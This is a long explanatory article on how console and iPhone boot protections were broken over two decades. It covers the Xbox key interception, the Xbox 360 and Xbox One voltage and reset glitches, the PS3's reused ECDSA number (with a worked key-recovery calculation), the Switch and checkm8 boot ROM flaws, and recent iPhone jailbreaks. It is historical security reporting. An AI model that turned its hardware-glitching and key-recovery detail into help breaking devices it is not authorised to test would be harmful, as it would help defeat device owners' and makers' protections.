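The Xbox kept its bootloader and kernel in an ordinary memory chip that an owner could replace. Microsoft therefore put the first start-up code in 512 bytes inside a chip that Nvidia made. This code contained a secret key, which it used to decrypt the bootloader. The bootloader then decrypted the kernel, and the kernel checked the signatures on games. A signature check at the first step would have needed no secret, but Steil explains that the code for one would not fit in 512 bytes.

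The Nvidia chip was separate from the processor, so the secret code had to travel between them every time the console started. Microsoft left that connection unencrypted and relied on its speed to keep people from reading it. *Keeping Secrets in Hardware* (Huang, 2002) describes how Andrew Huang, then a graduate student at MIT, read it. Commercial analysers for this type of connection cost upwards of $25,000. Huang instead designed a small circuit board that cost about $50, soldered it to the console and recorded the traffic with a reprogrammable chip left over from his thesis work. The job took three weeks of his spare time.

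Start-up code on the ordinary memory chip had at first misled Huang because it looked plausible, but it decrypted nothing. He thought it was a deliberate decoy, while Steil thought Microsoft had left an old version in by mistake.

Every Xbox had the same key, so extracting it from one console was enough for all of them. The start-up code checked the decrypted bootloader only by looking for a fixed 32-bit number near the end, so anyone with the key could write a bootloader that passed.

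Microsoft responded within months with a new key and a small hash check, and scrapped thousands of the old chips, for which Nvidia took a write-off. The new version was also insecure, but Microsoft did not scrap its stock a second time. Its hash check used an encryption algorithm that cryptographers had shown in 1996 to be unsuitable for hashing, because certain changes to the input leave the result the same. Hackers didn't need this flaw, because an older trick still worked. When a check failed, the start-up code was supposed to run off the end of memory and halt. It did so on the AMD processors in Microsoft's prototypes, but Microsoft switched to Intel at the last minute, and Intel's processors carry on from the beginning of memory, where an attacker could place code.

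Owners later found a way in without opening the console. Several approved games mishandled damaged saved-game files, and because all Xbox games ran with full control of the machine, a bug in one game was enough to take over the console. A similar bug in the Xbox's main menu let them make the takeover permanent. Microsoft fixed the menu and blocked the old versions, but one vulnerable copy was on the discs of games people had already bought. Steil concluded that Microsoft couldn't block that copy, because old games had to run on every Xbox.

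### The Xbox 360 and the reset pulse

Microsoft's next console, the Xbox 360, corrected most of these mistakes. Its boot ROM checked a proper signature, and its processor encrypted and hashed memory with keys that changed at every start, so intercepting data sent between chips no longer revealed much. A small program called a hypervisor ran beneath the games and was the only software allowed to approve code.

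People could play copied games on the Xbox 360 within about a year of its release, without defeating its signature checks. They altered the software inside the disc drive so that it reported copied discs as originals. The copied games still had Microsoft's valid signatures, so the console ran them.

Running unsigned code on the Xbox 360 was much harder. Two early versions of the kernel had a serious flaw, and every known method required the console to start one of them. Microsoft eventually blocked both versions. According to Free60's *The Xbox 360 reset glitch hack*, the hypervisor was small enough to check thoroughly, and no newer version seemed to have a usable flaw.

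GliGli and a collaborator called Tiros attacked the Xbox 360's processor. At each stage of start-up, the console compares the hash of the next program with a stored value. They found that a very short pulse on the processor's reset line, sent while the processor was running slowly, did not restart it but often made the comparison return a match. The console then ran whatever program came next. Hackaday's *run unsigned code on any xbox* (2011) reported in late August that the method worked on every model, including the redesigned slim one.

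An owner had to solder a fast programmable chip into the console, which then restarted itself until an attempt worked. On average, one attempt in four succeeded. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. The owner might wait a few minutes each time the console started.

GliGli called the attack unpatchable. Microsoft had put fuses in the Xbox 360's processor, tiny links that an update can blow permanently to mark older software as withdrawn. But on the slim model, the first program to run after the boot ROM did not check the fuses, so attackers could reinstall an old, validly signed version of that program. Attackers have done the same with Secure Boot bootloaders on PCs.

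Prado writes that Microsoft slowed the attack on older models with an update that changed their start-up sequence, but removed the flaw only in later hardware. The attack improved after the console's commercial life was over. According to Positive Labs' *Xbox 360 security in details*, modders had only a slow, unreliable method for almost six years. Its author bought a used console for around $30 in 2021 and went back to the problem. With others, he found a more precise way to slow the processor, which made start-up almost instant. He then worked on a version that needed no added chip because the console's own management controller could send the pulse.

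### The PlayStation 3 and the repeated number

Sony at first let owners install Linux on the PlayStation 3, in an area isolated from the games. It dropped the feature from the slim model in 2009. It removed the feature from older consoles in April 2010, after George Hotz, a hacker known for unlocking the iPhone, used it to attack the hypervisor. The fail0verflow speakers argued that the serious attacks began only after Sony closed the machine to hobbyists.

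In August 2010 a company began selling a USB stick that exploited a bug to take control of the PlayStation 3's kernel. The hypervisor was still intact, but it did not check what the kernel or the games ran, so the stick was enough to play copied games. Sony fixed the bug with an update.

In December fail0verflow reported a worse failure. The group had found a bug in the code that loads the list of revoked programs, which Sony would have used to respond to a break. They used the bug to obtain keys for decrypting Sony's software, and could then examine the signatures.

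Sony signed programs with a standard method called ECDSA, which needs a random number, m, besides the private key, k, and the program's hash, e. The maker keeps m secret and should never use it again. The signature consists of two numbers, R and S. R depends only on m, through a calculation that nobody can reverse in practice. S is:

S = (e + k × R) ÷ m

All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a fixed, public prime number. Someone who sees one signature knows e, R and S, but has one equation with two unknowns, k and m.

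Sony's software used the same m every time. Two programs with hashes e₁ and e₂ then have the same R, which is how an outsider can spot the mistake, and their signatures are:

S₁ = (e₁ + k × R) ÷ m

S₂ = (e₂ + k × R) ÷ m

Subtracting one from the other removes the private key:

S₁ − S₂ = (e₁ − e₂) ÷ m

Everything here is public except m, so:

m = (e₁ − e₂) ÷ (S₁ − S₂)

With m known, the first equation gives the private key:

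k = (m × S₁ − e₁) ÷ R

This can be checked with small numbers. Suppose the prime is 101, the private key is 23, the repeated number is 5, and R is 7. The first program's hash is 40. Then 40 + 23 × 7 = 201, which leaves a remainder of 100 when divided by 101, and 100 ÷ 5 gives S₁ = 20. The second program's hash is 15, so 15 + 23 × 7 = 176, which leaves a remainder of 75, and 75 ÷ 5 gives S₂ = 15.

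An outsider sees the hashes 40 and 15 and the signatures (7, 20) and (7, 15). He computes m = (40 − 15) ÷ (20 − 15) = 5. Then k = (5 × 20 − 40) ÷ 7 = 60 ÷ 7. Since 60 is not a multiple of 7, he adds 101, which doesn't change the remainder on division by 101, and gets 161 ÷ 7 = 23. This is the private key, and with it he can sign any program as Sony. Real keys are dozens of digits long, but the calculation takes the same few steps.

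SiliconANGLE's *Cryptography fail for Sony Playstation 3* (2011) reported that Hotz published the console's root key, the key for the earliest programs in the start-up chain, four days after the talk. Sony could neither update nor revoke those programs, according to bushing and colleagues, so the chain of trust had failed on every console already sold, which they put at more than 35 million.

Sony recovered only partly, by releasing system software that used new keys and making new games require it. Owners who installed the update could no longer run self-signed programs, and those who refused it lost online play and the newest games. Later consoles had a corrected root program. Like AACS LA with its Blu-ray keys, Sony could protect future releases but could not undo the break for consoles and games already in people's homes.

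### The Switch and its boot ROM

Nintendo built the Switch around the Tegra X1, an Nvidia chip that some Android devices also used. The chip's boot ROM included a recovery mode that accepted software over USB, so that a factory or repair shop could revive a dead device. This mode was supposed to run only signed software, but its USB code did not properly limit the length of one kind of message. An over-long message could therefore overwrite memory that controlled what the processor did next, before the console checked any signature.

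Several groups found the flaw independently. The group ReSwitched, whose member Kate Temkin wrote the disclosure report, planned to publish on 15 June 2018, or earlier if someone else did. One reason it gave was that another group had said it would sell access to a similar attack. fail0verflow's *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit* describes a separate 90-day notice to Google, due to expire on 25 April. Someone else published the flaw on 23 April, and both groups then released their work.

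Nintendo had already sold at least 14 million consoles with this flaw, according to Daring Fireball's *Nvidia Tegra Flaw Allows Nintendo Switch to Be Jailbroken* (2018). The attack required a cable and had to be repeated each time the console started. It didn't change the console's own storage, so an owner could switch between Linux and Nintendo's system, and fail0verflow considered the attack undetectable by Nintendo's software at the time.

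Nintendo corrected the flaw at the factory from the middle of 2018 and moved to a revised Nvidia chip in 2019. It has sold more than 150 million Switches, so most never had the flaw. Owners of the later models needed a modchip that glitched the processor, which meant opening the console and soldering, or paying someone to do it.

### Lawsuits, bans and remote disabling

Console makers also took legal action against people who distributed the breaks. In January 2011 Sony sued Hotz and members of fail0verflow, partly under the DMCA. Hotz settled that spring and accepted a permanent court order not to attack Sony's products, but copies of the key had spread far beyond his website.

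Nintendo had more success against businesses. In 2020, American prosecutors charged three leaders of Team Xecuter, which sold Switch modchips. One of them, Gary Bowser, was sentenced to 40 months in prison in February 2022 and owed Nintendo $14.5 million from the criminal case and a civil suit. In March 2024 the developers of Yuzu, a program that ran Switch games on a PC, agreed to pay Nintendo $2.4 million and shut down. Yuzu decrypted games with keys taken from a console, and people who had those keys could play the games without owning a Switch. Other developers continued to circulate copies of Yuzu's published code.

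Online bans, like attestation, withhold a service that the maker still controls. In November 2009 Microsoft banned modified Xbox 360s, mostly ones with altered disc drives, from its online service. Microsoft said only that the bans affected a small percentage of its 20 million members. Press estimates ranged from 600,000 to one million, which would be 3 to 5%. The banned consoles still played games offline. Sony announced permanent bans for modified PlayStation 3s in February 2011. Owners who jailbreak a PlayStation 4 also lose access to Sony's network. Prado thinks this loss outweighs any benefit of running unsigned code for people who value online play.

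Nintendo can detect signs of copying even without finding altered software. Each Switch cartridge has its own certificate, which the console presents online, so Nintendo can tell when the same cartridge seems to be in two places. This check can lead it to ban the wrong person. In 2025 a buyer of second-hand games reported being banned, apparently because an earlier owner had copied a cartridge. Nintendo lifted the ban after seeing evidence of the purchase.

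Nintendo claimed a stronger power over the Switch 2, which went on sale in June 2025. The American version of its user agreement, revised the month before, says that Nintendo may make a device "permanently unusable in whole or in part" if the customer breaks the rules on copying and modification. Within weeks of the launch, people who had used a cartridge that imitates genuine ones reported that Nintendo had banned their consoles from online services, though the consoles could still play games offline. There seems to be no confirmed case of Nintendo disabling an entire console, and the agreement does not explain how it would do so. Nintendo would presumably have to send the instruction over the internet, so an owner could avoid it by keeping the console offline, but would lose updates, downloads and online play.

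Few owners modify their consoles even when they can. By late 2010, about a million people had used the Homebrew Channel, the main launcher for unofficial software on Nintendo's Wii, according to bushing and colleagues. That was equal to about 1.4% of the 73 million Wiis sold, although the group estimated that 30 million had a bootloader with a known weakness. The figure leaves out people who only played copied games. No reliable count exists of modified Xbox 360s, PlayStation 3s or Switches.

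### The PlayStation 5 and Switch 2 so far

The PlayStation 5 went on sale in November 2020, and hackers published the first working attack on its kernel in October 2022. Prado lists two other attacks. One chained five bugs, starting from the software that runs Blu-ray menus, and the other defeated the hypervisor in the console's earliest system versions. Sony can fix such bugs with updates, so the attacks mostly help owners who have left their consoles on old software, and those owners can't play online.

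At the end of December 2025, someone posted what appeared to be keys from the PlayStation 5's boot ROM. TechSpot called the leak alleged and traced it largely to one blog's report, though a second figure in the hacking community had supported the claim. Sony cannot change the keys in existing consoles, but the leak alone does not provide a jailbreak, according to Notebookcheck's *Sony faces an unfixable PS5 vulnerability as BootROM keys are dumped*.

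How useful the leaked keys are to attackers depends on what they do. According to TechSpot, they verify the signature on the bootloader. If that is all they do, nobody can use them to sign software as Sony, as people could with the PlayStation 3's private key. If the leaked set also includes keys that decrypt the bootloader, researchers can read it and search it for bugs, which would fit Notebookcheck's warning that the leak makes future attacks easier. Prado's 2026 history mentions no attack that uses the keys, but it covers only selected cases.

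The Switch 2 has done better so far. On the day it went on sale, the security researcher David Buchanan ran a little of his own code inside one of its programs, but he did not gain control of the operating system. Nobody appears to have published a full jailbreak since, but the console is less than two years old. The start-up protection on the Xbox 360 and PlayStation 3 lasted longer than that before it failed. Among consoles of this generation and the one before, only Microsoft's Xbox One has a much longer record. Its boot ROM resisted public attack until 2026.

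## The Xbox One, which held for twelve years

Microsoft released the Xbox One in November 2013, two years after hackers used the reset glitch to break the Xbox 360's security. Tony Chen, an engineer who had worked on Xbox security since 2011, designed its protection with Microsoft's hardware team and AMD, which made the main chip. He described the design publicly in October 2019. In *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, Chen (2019) wrote that hackers had modified every earlier console to play copied games, but that the Xbox One and the PlayStation 4 had gone almost six years without being hacked. He was wrong about the PlayStation 4, because hackers had published an attack on its kernel in December 2017, and owners who had kept old system software were soon playing copied games. Nobody publicly took control of the Xbox One's start-up sequence until March 2026, more than twelve years after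 its release.

### An owner with cheap tools

Chen's team treated the console's owner as the attacker, according to the firmware company 3mdeb's account of his talk, *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019). The team assumed that the owner could reach every pin on the circuit board and replace any part with a device that imitated it. They therefore could not trust anything the main chip read from flash storage, the hard disk, the disc drive or even working memory. They trusted only the chip itself, because AMD built it with 28-nanometre circuits, which are too small to alter cheaply.

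Chen accepted that someone with a chip maker's laboratory could still get in. Microsoft wanted an attack to cost more than ten games, or about $600 at $60 a game. Someone who pays $50 for a modchip recovers the money by copying one game, but someone who pays $600 has to copy ten. The higher price is meant to deter owners who want free games, but it does not deter a researcher who attacks the console out of curiosity. If the researcher finds a method that others can repeat cheaply, the price falls for everyone.

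The main chip contains a small security processor, separate from the main processor, which runs games. The security processor starts first and runs a chain of trust from its own boot ROM, recording each stage's hash in registers like those of a TPM. The boot ROM reads the next program from flash storage and decrypts it with a key that no later stage can use. Other keys become unavailable once the stage that needs them has finished. The main processor stays off until the security processor has loaded the checked software into memory.

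A hacker who takes over a later stage therefore can't get the earlier keys. The keys also change between software versions, so keys taken from one version can't decrypt later updates and games, according to Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the abstract of the talk that announced the eventual break.

The chip decrypts each game and encrypts it again under a different key before writing it to working memory, so a probe on the memory's connections picks up nothing readable. Fuses stop an owner from reinstalling an older, flawed version of the system. Most of the operating system is read-only, and the console checks it at every start, so restarting it removes an attacker's changes.

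Microsoft could fix everything except the boot ROM with an update, and it could keep consoles that had not installed the update off its online service. The boot ROM contains only about 19 KB of code, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*, so checking every line was practical. Nobody has published a software bug in it.

Microsoft also designed the boot ROM to resist glitching. The CyberSec Guru's *How the Xbox One Was Finally Hacked After 12 Years*, an unsigned summary of the 2026 talk, lists the main defences. The Xbox 360 attack had used an exposed reset line and a way to slow the processor, and the Xbox One has neither. Microsoft disabled the debug ports that engineers normally use to watch a chip at work. The boot ROM pauses 37 times for random periods, which make up about half of its roughly 300,000 instructions, so an attacker cannot time a glitch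 to a fixed moment after power-on. It also keeps a running hash at 13 checkpoints and stops if a step is missing. Memory protection divides the code into compartments, so an attacker who hijacks one cannot reach the rest.

### Developer mode and the incentive to attack

In 2016 Microsoft gave owners a legal way to run their own programs. Anyone who registered as a developer could switch the console into developer mode and install software that Microsoft had not approved for its store. Users of the technology forum Hacker News describe running emulators of older consoles this way. They recall a fee of about $20, which one said Microsoft had since dropped. Developer mode does not run copied games.

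The forum's users disagree about how much this mattered. Some think the Xbox One lasted because hobbyists already had what they wanted and most of its games were also on the PC. Another user wrote that the people who broke the Xbox 360 "badly wanted to attack this system" but its defences were too strong for them. These are opinions, and no published study separates the effects of the hardware, developer mode and the choice of games.

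Developer mode cannot explain why the Xbox One held for its first two years, because it did not exist yet, although Microsoft had promised in 2013 that owners would eventually be able to use their consoles for development. The number of people who owned the console may have mattered throughout. Sony sold more than twice as many consoles as Microsoft in that generation, as Microsoft told Brazil's competition authority in 2022, so a break of the PlayStation 4 was useful to more people.

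The PlayStation 3 seems to support the argument for developer mode, since fail0verflow said the serious attacks on it began when Sony removed Linux. But a Hacker News user suggested that hobbyists who had Linux spent years attacking the hypervisor beneath it, which was hard to break, and overlooked an easier way in through the part of the system that ran games. If so, Linux delayed the break partly by drawing attackers to a harder target.

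The Xbox One's hardware also kept some attacks from spreading. In 2024 a group released Collateral Damage, an attack on the kernel of the environment where the console runs apps. Microsoft had put that environment, the games and the host system in separate compartments, and the attack never reached the host. Other people still used it to obtain decrypted copies of games. One of its developers wrote, in crtasm's Hacker News thread *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'*, that he did not consider it a proper hack of the console, and that his group had not expected games to be readable from the app environment. The twelve-year record therefore applies only to the start-up sequence and the host, since some games were exposed about two years before it ended.

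Weak incentives probably reduced the number of people who worked on the console for long. The design better explains why those who tried made so little progress, because the attack that finally succeeded took a specialist about two years and did not depend on a software mistake by Microsoft.

### Two voltage drops

That specialist was Markus Gaasedelen, a security researcher who had worked on the original Xbox. He had never glitched a chip before he began on the Xbox One in early 2024. He presented the attack, which he called Bliss, at the RE//verse conference in March 2026.

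The debug ports were disabled, so he had to build equipment that tracked the boot ROM's progress indirectly, partly from small changes in the chip's power use. He learned to redirect the processor with a single glitch, but this gave him control of only one memory compartment. To escape it, he needed to stop the console from setting up the compartments at all.

Bliss therefore briefly drops the chip's voltage twice during the same start-up. The first drop makes the processor skip setting up memory protection. The second disturbs the processor while it copies part of the next program from flash storage. The owner can put any data in that storage, and the disturbed processor starts running it as code.

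This happens before the boot ROM has checked the program's signatures or lost access to its keys. Gaasedelen could therefore decrypt every later stage and run unsigned software at any level, including the hypervisor.

The search for the right moments took between about 100,000 and several million automatic restarts, according to Semiconductor Engineering. Each drop in voltage succeeds about 1% of the time, and the attack needs both:

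0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one success in 10,000 attempts

The Xbox 360's reset glitch, by comparison, worked about once in four attempts.

The Turkish site DonanımHaber's *“Kırılamaz” denilen Xbox One 13 yıl sonra kırıldı* and the Russian site iGuides' *Xbox One впервые взломали* give a much lower success rate, about one in a million. The CyberSec Guru reports that the attack succeeds within 1 to 30 minutes in the laboratory. If 10,000 attempts take 30 minutes, the console makes between five and six attempts a second, which is plausible because each one ends long before the operating system loads. At that speed, a million attempts would take 50 hours. The one-in-a-million figure therefore fits the search, or an early version of the attack, better than the finished attack.

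### Which consoles it affects

Gaasedelen showed the attack only on the original 2013 model. It does not work on the later One S and One X, according to Pure Xbox and TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked*. By the end of 2014, Microsoft had switched on monitors inside the chip that detect sudden drops in voltage, The CyberSec Guru reports, and later models divide the security processor's work between two cores. *Hardening With Hardware* (Weston, 2018), a set of Microsoft slides, lists protection against glitching as a feature of the One X.

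The date of the monitors suggests that "the 2013 model" may be too broad. Microsoft sold consoles in the original case until after the One S appeared in 2016, and those made after 2014 may also resist the attack. In November 2014 Microsoft said that it had shipped almost 10 million consoles, so Bliss may be able to open roughly that many.

Gaasedelen suspects that an attacker could glitch the monitors themselves, because the chip has to decide at some point whether to act on them. Nobody has publicly shown this, and he has said he does not plan to work on the newer models.

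### Since March 2026

In March, TechSpot reported speculation that developers would build a modchip to automate the Bliss attack, but none appeared to be on sale by early October. One user in the same Hacker News thread thought a modchip unlikely, because the hardware would be illegal under the DMCA and would work on only one old model. Pure Xbox expected few owners to attempt such a difficult modification.

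Money would not be the main obstacle. According to The CyberSec Guru, the necessary parts are little more than a cheap programmable board and some wiring, although fitting them takes soldering skill. A commercial modchip would probably cost far less than $600, in which case the original model would fail Chen's own test. But owners have less to gain than they did in 2013, because second-hand Xbox One games now often cost much less than $60 and many of them run better on a PC.

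The attack may be more useful for repairs. Microsoft paired each console's disc drive with its circuit board, so an owner cannot simply install a replacement drive. Someone who controls the boot ROM could remove that pairing, or revive a console whose storage has worn out. Archivists could decrypt games and system software that may otherwise become unusable when Microsoft closes its servers. Gaasedelen said these were his purposes and that he no longer plays video games.

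Microsoft can still block consoles from its online service, but attestation no longer separates modified consoles from unmodified ones, because an attacker who controls a console from the boot ROM onwards can make it send false reports about its software. The service can still recognise a 2013 model, as a user in crtasm's thread pointed out. Microsoft could refuse them all, but that would cut off every owner who had done nothing wrong. CyberLink faced the same choice over Intel's unpatched chips and kept accepting them. There is no report that Microsoft has blocked the 2013 model.

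### Whether twelve years counts as success

After Bliss, a user in crtasm's thread concluded that physical access makes any security pointless, given enough time, skill and resources. Gaasedelen's work partly supports this. Microsoft had a custom chip, a boot ROM with no known bugs and a team that expected glitching, and one determined researcher still got in. He needed time more than money, so a target set in dollars did not measure what it would take to stop him.

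The rest of the claim is a forecast. The One S went on sale in August 2016 and the One X in November 2017, and nobody has publicly broken the boot ROM of either. They may be broken later, but an attack on a chip without working glitch monitors doesn't show that they will be. Other makers are also improving their defences. According to another user in the thread, the Switch 2 runs its most sensitive start-up code on two cores in lockstep and compares the results, so a glitch has to cause the same error in both to go undetected.

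The Xbox One's protection was clearly useful to Microsoft, which earned its money from games sold while the console was current. Microsoft stopped making the console in 2020, more than five years before Gaasedelen's talk. While it was being made, owners had no modchip that let them play copied games, whereas Xbox 360 owners could play copies within about a year of that console's release. How much extra revenue this brought in is unknown, because some people who would have copied a game would never have bought it.

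The result looks worse if the aim is to restrict a machine for as long as it works. Millions of 2013 consoles may still turn on, and Microsoft can't update their boot ROMs or collect the consoles. Owners willing to solder could keep theirs offline and run whatever they liked.

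## The iPhone: from routine jailbreaks to rare ones

Apple has restricted which programs an iPhone runs since the first model went on sale in June 2007. A console maker defends one design for years, whereas Apple releases new hardware every year and can send fixes to more than a billion phones. Even so, for about a decade hobbyists broke most versions of the phone's software, often within weeks. As of late 2026 there is no public jailbreak for current iPhones, but specialists with enough money or skill can still break into them.

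### How an iPhone refuses a program

The boot ROM and the chain of trust let an iPhone start only Apple's operating system, iOS, which in turn checks every app's signature. An app from the App Store carries Apple's signature. A developer testing a program on her own phone signs it with a certificate from Apple, and a free certificate expires after seven days. The kernel checks code as it loads into memory, so an altered app will not run, and an ordinary app cannot download and execute new machine code.

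Each app also runs in a sandbox, which keeps it away from other apps' files and from the system. An attacker who takes over one app therefore controls little until he finds a second bug, usually in the kernel.

A kernel bug used to be enough for a jailbreak. Starting with the A12 chip in 2018, Apple moved control over which memory may hold executable code into a small protected layer that the kernel cannot override, so an attacker has to defeat that layer separately. Apple states that this layer enforces signed code on all its platforms except macOS, which is "designed to run any code". Apple has sold the same M1 chip in iPads and Macs, so the iPad's restriction is a policy choice, not a hardware limit.

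The Secure Enclave, a separate processor that Apple's *Hardware security overview* lists among the chip's security components, guards the keys to the owner's data and limits guesses at the passcode, but it can also get in the way of a jailbreak. On the iPhone 8 and iPhone X, owners have to turn off the passcode and Face ID to use the main jailbreak tool, according to iClarified's *iPhone Jailbreak Guide* (2026), because the tool needs the phone to start through recovery mode, and since iOS 14 the Enclave has withheld the owner's data when the phone starts that way.

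### No way back to an old version

Attackers on the Xbox 360 and on PCs reinstalled old, flawed software that still had a valid signature. Apple closed this route by making each signature specific to one phone and one installation. The phone sends Apple's server the identity of its chip, hashes of the software and a random number, and the server signs the combination only if Apple still approves that version. Apple usually withdraws approval within weeks of releasing a replacement. Until Apple added the random number in 2011, owners saved these signatures and reused them later.

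This makes a jailbreak easy to lose. iDownloadBlog's *With iOS 26 over the horizon*, an opinion piece on a site for jailbreakers, describes owners whose phones would no longer start after one faulty modification. They had to restore their phones, which installed the current version of iOS and removed the jailbreak, and many of them gave up.

### The record since 2007

Hackers had access to the first iPhone's files within about two weeks of its release. In 2010, 38 days after the iPhone 4's release, the website JailbreakMe began letting owners jailbreak it by opening a page and moving a slider. The table gives some later dates. It leaves out tools that relied on a boot ROM flaw in older chips, because they are weak evidence of how secure the software was.

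| Software | Released | First public jailbreak | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First iPhone | 29 June 2007 | about 10 July 2007 | 11 days |
| iOS 6 | 19 September 2012 | 4 February 2013 | 138 days |
| iOS 7 | 18 September 2013 | 22 December 2013 | 95 days |
| iOS 8 | 17 September 2014 | 22 October 2014 | 35 days |
| iOS 9 | 16 September 2015 | 14 October 2015 | 28 days |
| iOS 14 | 16 September 2020 | 28 February 2021 | 165 days |
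| iOS 26 | 15 September 2025 | 7 August 2026 | 326 days |
| iOS 27 | 14 September 2026 | None released | |

The waits for a jailbreak did not lengthen steadily, and iOS 9 was jailbroken faster than iOS 6. The quality of the jailbreaks declined more clearly. Until iOS 9, the best ones survived a restart. For about ten years afterwards none did, according to the German site MacTechNews in *Neuer persistenter, untethered Jailbreak für iOS demonstriert*, so owners had to reapply the jailbreak after every restart.

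Clubic's *La renaissance du jailbreak* (2026) gives May 2020 as the date of the last jailbreak to cover the newest iPhones. That month, a tool called unc0ver worked on every model with the current software. Apple fixed the flaw it exploited nine days later. A later version of unc0ver did work on the new iPhone 12 in February 2021, but only with software that Apple had already replaced. The jailbreak for iOS 26 covered none of the six most recent generations of phones, from the iPhone 12 to the iPhone 17. When it appeared, Apple had long stopped signing the two versions it supported.

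### Two flaws in the boot ROM

In September 2019 a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, an attack on the boot ROM's USB recovery mode. It worked on every model from the iPhone 4S to the iPhone X, and MacRumors' *Checkm8 Exploit Opens Door to Unpatchable Jailbreak* (2019) put the number of affected devices in the hundreds of millions. The previous public boot ROM exploit dated from 2010.

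Like the Switch's flaw, checkm8 needed a cable, and the owner had to repeat the attack after each restart. Apple could not fix the flaw in existing phones, but it eventually stopped releasing new versions of iOS for them. The iPhone X never received iOS 17, so its owner can keep jailbreaking it indefinitely, though fewer and fewer apps support its software.

The A12 and A13 chips did not have the checkm8 flaw, and the security firm Trail of Bits, in *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019), urged journalists and activists to buy phones that used them. In June 2026, however, the Barcelona company Paradigm Shift published usbliter8, which exploits a different boot ROM flaw in those chips. Paganini (2026) compared it to checkm8 in *usbliter8 Brings Unpatchable BootROM Exploit to Apple A12 and A13 Devices*. The chips' USB controllers mishandle certain data packets and so expose the memory that the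 boot ROM uses, according to TechSpot, and Apple corrected the fault from the A14 onwards. The iPhone 11 has an A13 chip and still gets new versions of iOS. Paradigm Shift sells hacking tools to governments, as Belic (2026) noted in *A new unpatchable flaw in Apple chips opens the door*, and it is unclear how long the company had known about the flaw.

### Which iPhones have a public jailbreak in late 2026

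Usbliter8 is a demonstration and does not give owners a jailbreak by itself. The main tool for newer phones is Dopamine. Its developer, Lars Fröder, released version 3.0 on 7 August 2026, and MacRumors' *iOS 26 Gets First Jailbreak Thanks to Dopamine* (2026) reported that it was the first to work on iOS 26. The latest version of iOS that owners of each phone can jailbreak, as iClarified listed them that month, is as follows:

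| iPhone | Chip | Latest version with a public jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 6s, 7, first SE | A9, A10 | 15.8.8 |
| 8, X | A11 | 16.7.16 |
| XS, XR | A12 | 18.7.1 |
| 11, second SE | A13 | 26.0.1 |
| 12 to 15, third SE | A14 to A17 Pro | 17.3.1 |
| 16, 17 | A18, A19 | None |

DonanımHaber's *iOS 26 için ilk jailbreak aracı "Dopamine 3.0" yayınlandı* gives nearly the same limits, adding only a few test versions of iOS.

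The row for the iPhone 12 to 15 is less generous than it looks. Apple replaced iOS 17.3.1 in March 2024, so an owner can use Dopamine only if she has declined every update since then. Someone who decides today that she wants a jailbreak can't go back. Some sites exploit this demand with tools that do not work. One called nekoJB claimed to jailbreak iOS 26, but the security company Corellium found that its online version only installed profiles and shortcuts, according to SlashGear's *Can You Jailbreak iOS 26?*

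The newest iPhones can still be jailbroken. On 16 October 2026, at the Hexacon conference in Paris, the security company Calif jailbroke an iPhone 18 Pro running iOS 27.0.1, and the jailbreak survived a restart. A week later it did the same to the folding iPhone Duo on the day that phone went on sale. Stefan Esser of Calif said the company might publish a demonstration of the technique but did not plan to release a tool for ordinary users, according to *iPhone Duo взломали в день старта продаж* (2026). Such a tool would once have attracted millions of users. Calif had told Apple about the flaws or was about to. Ten days after the Paris talk, Apple released iOS 27.2, which fixed most of them, according to iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* (2026).

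### Memory that checks its own labels

Most serious attacks on phones use memory errors, in which a program writes past the end of the space it has reserved or keeps using space it has given up. The attacker arranges for something valuable to be in the memory the program wrongly uses. Apple's defense, Memory Integrity Enforcement, arrived with the A19 chip in September 2025 and builds on a design that the chip company Arm published in 2019.

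The processor gives each small block of memory a four-bit label and puts the same label in the pointer, the address the program uses to reach the block. At each access the processor compares the two labels and stops the program if they differ. Neighbouring blocks have different labels, so a write that runs past the end of one block causes a mismatch. When the program frees a block, the system changes its label, so old pointers to it stop working. With 16 possible labels, an attacker's blind guess fails about 15 times in 16, and a wrong guess usually crashes the program. Apple also had to keep attackers from reading the labels, which the original design did not guarantee.

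Apple tested the system against exploit chains that attackers had used before and could not rebuild any of them, according to Expert Insights' *Apple's New iPhone Brings Major Security Advances To Fight Spyware*. ElcomSoft's *New Security Features and Low-Level Extraction of iOS 26* gives some independent support, reporting that the company's software for extracting data from phones worked on earlier chips but failed on the A19. ElcomSoft makes that software, so it had an interest in reporting that it still worked.

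Calif's jailbreak got past this protection 13 months after Apple introduced it. Earlier in 2026, Calif had defeated the same protection on a Mac with an M5 chip, and iTnews reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview helped it build that exploit in under a week. Calif also used AI for the iPhone jailbreak but did not say how. In its account of the Mac exploit, Calif described such defences as a way to make exploitation harder when nobody can prevent it entirely. AI may make exploitation easier again, but it also helps defenders. Apple credited Anthropic with three of the fixes in iOS 27.2 and OpenAI with four.

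### What a break is worth

Companies that buy exploits and resell them to governments advertise prices, which give a rough measure of how hard the iPhone is to attack. In November 2015 one of them, Zerodium, said it had paid $1 million for a way to jailbreak iOS 9 through a web page. By January 2019 it was offering $2 million for an attack that needed no action from the phone's owner. In April 2024 a competitor, Crowdfense, offered $5 million to $7 million. Apple's maximum reward for reporting such an attack rose from $200,000 in 2016 to $1 million in 2019 and $2 million in 2025, with bonuses that could take the total above $5 million.

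These are maximum prices, and nobody publishes what buyers pay. They have not always moved in the same direction. In May 2020 Zerodium stopped buying several kinds of iPhone exploit for a few months because researchers had offered it too many. In its announcement of Memory Integrity Enforcement, Apple says that spyware makers' exploit chains cost millions of dollars (quoted in Willison, 2025).

The advertised prices are for exploit chains that take over a stranger's phone silently from a distance. An owner needs less, because she can unlock her own phone, connect a cable and install an app. But the prices affect her indirectly, because a jailbreak tool contains some of the same parts. Once someone publishes the tool, Apple fixes the flaw, and the finder gives up a payment that may be worth more than a house and that earlier hackers were not offered.

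### Why fewer owners wanted one

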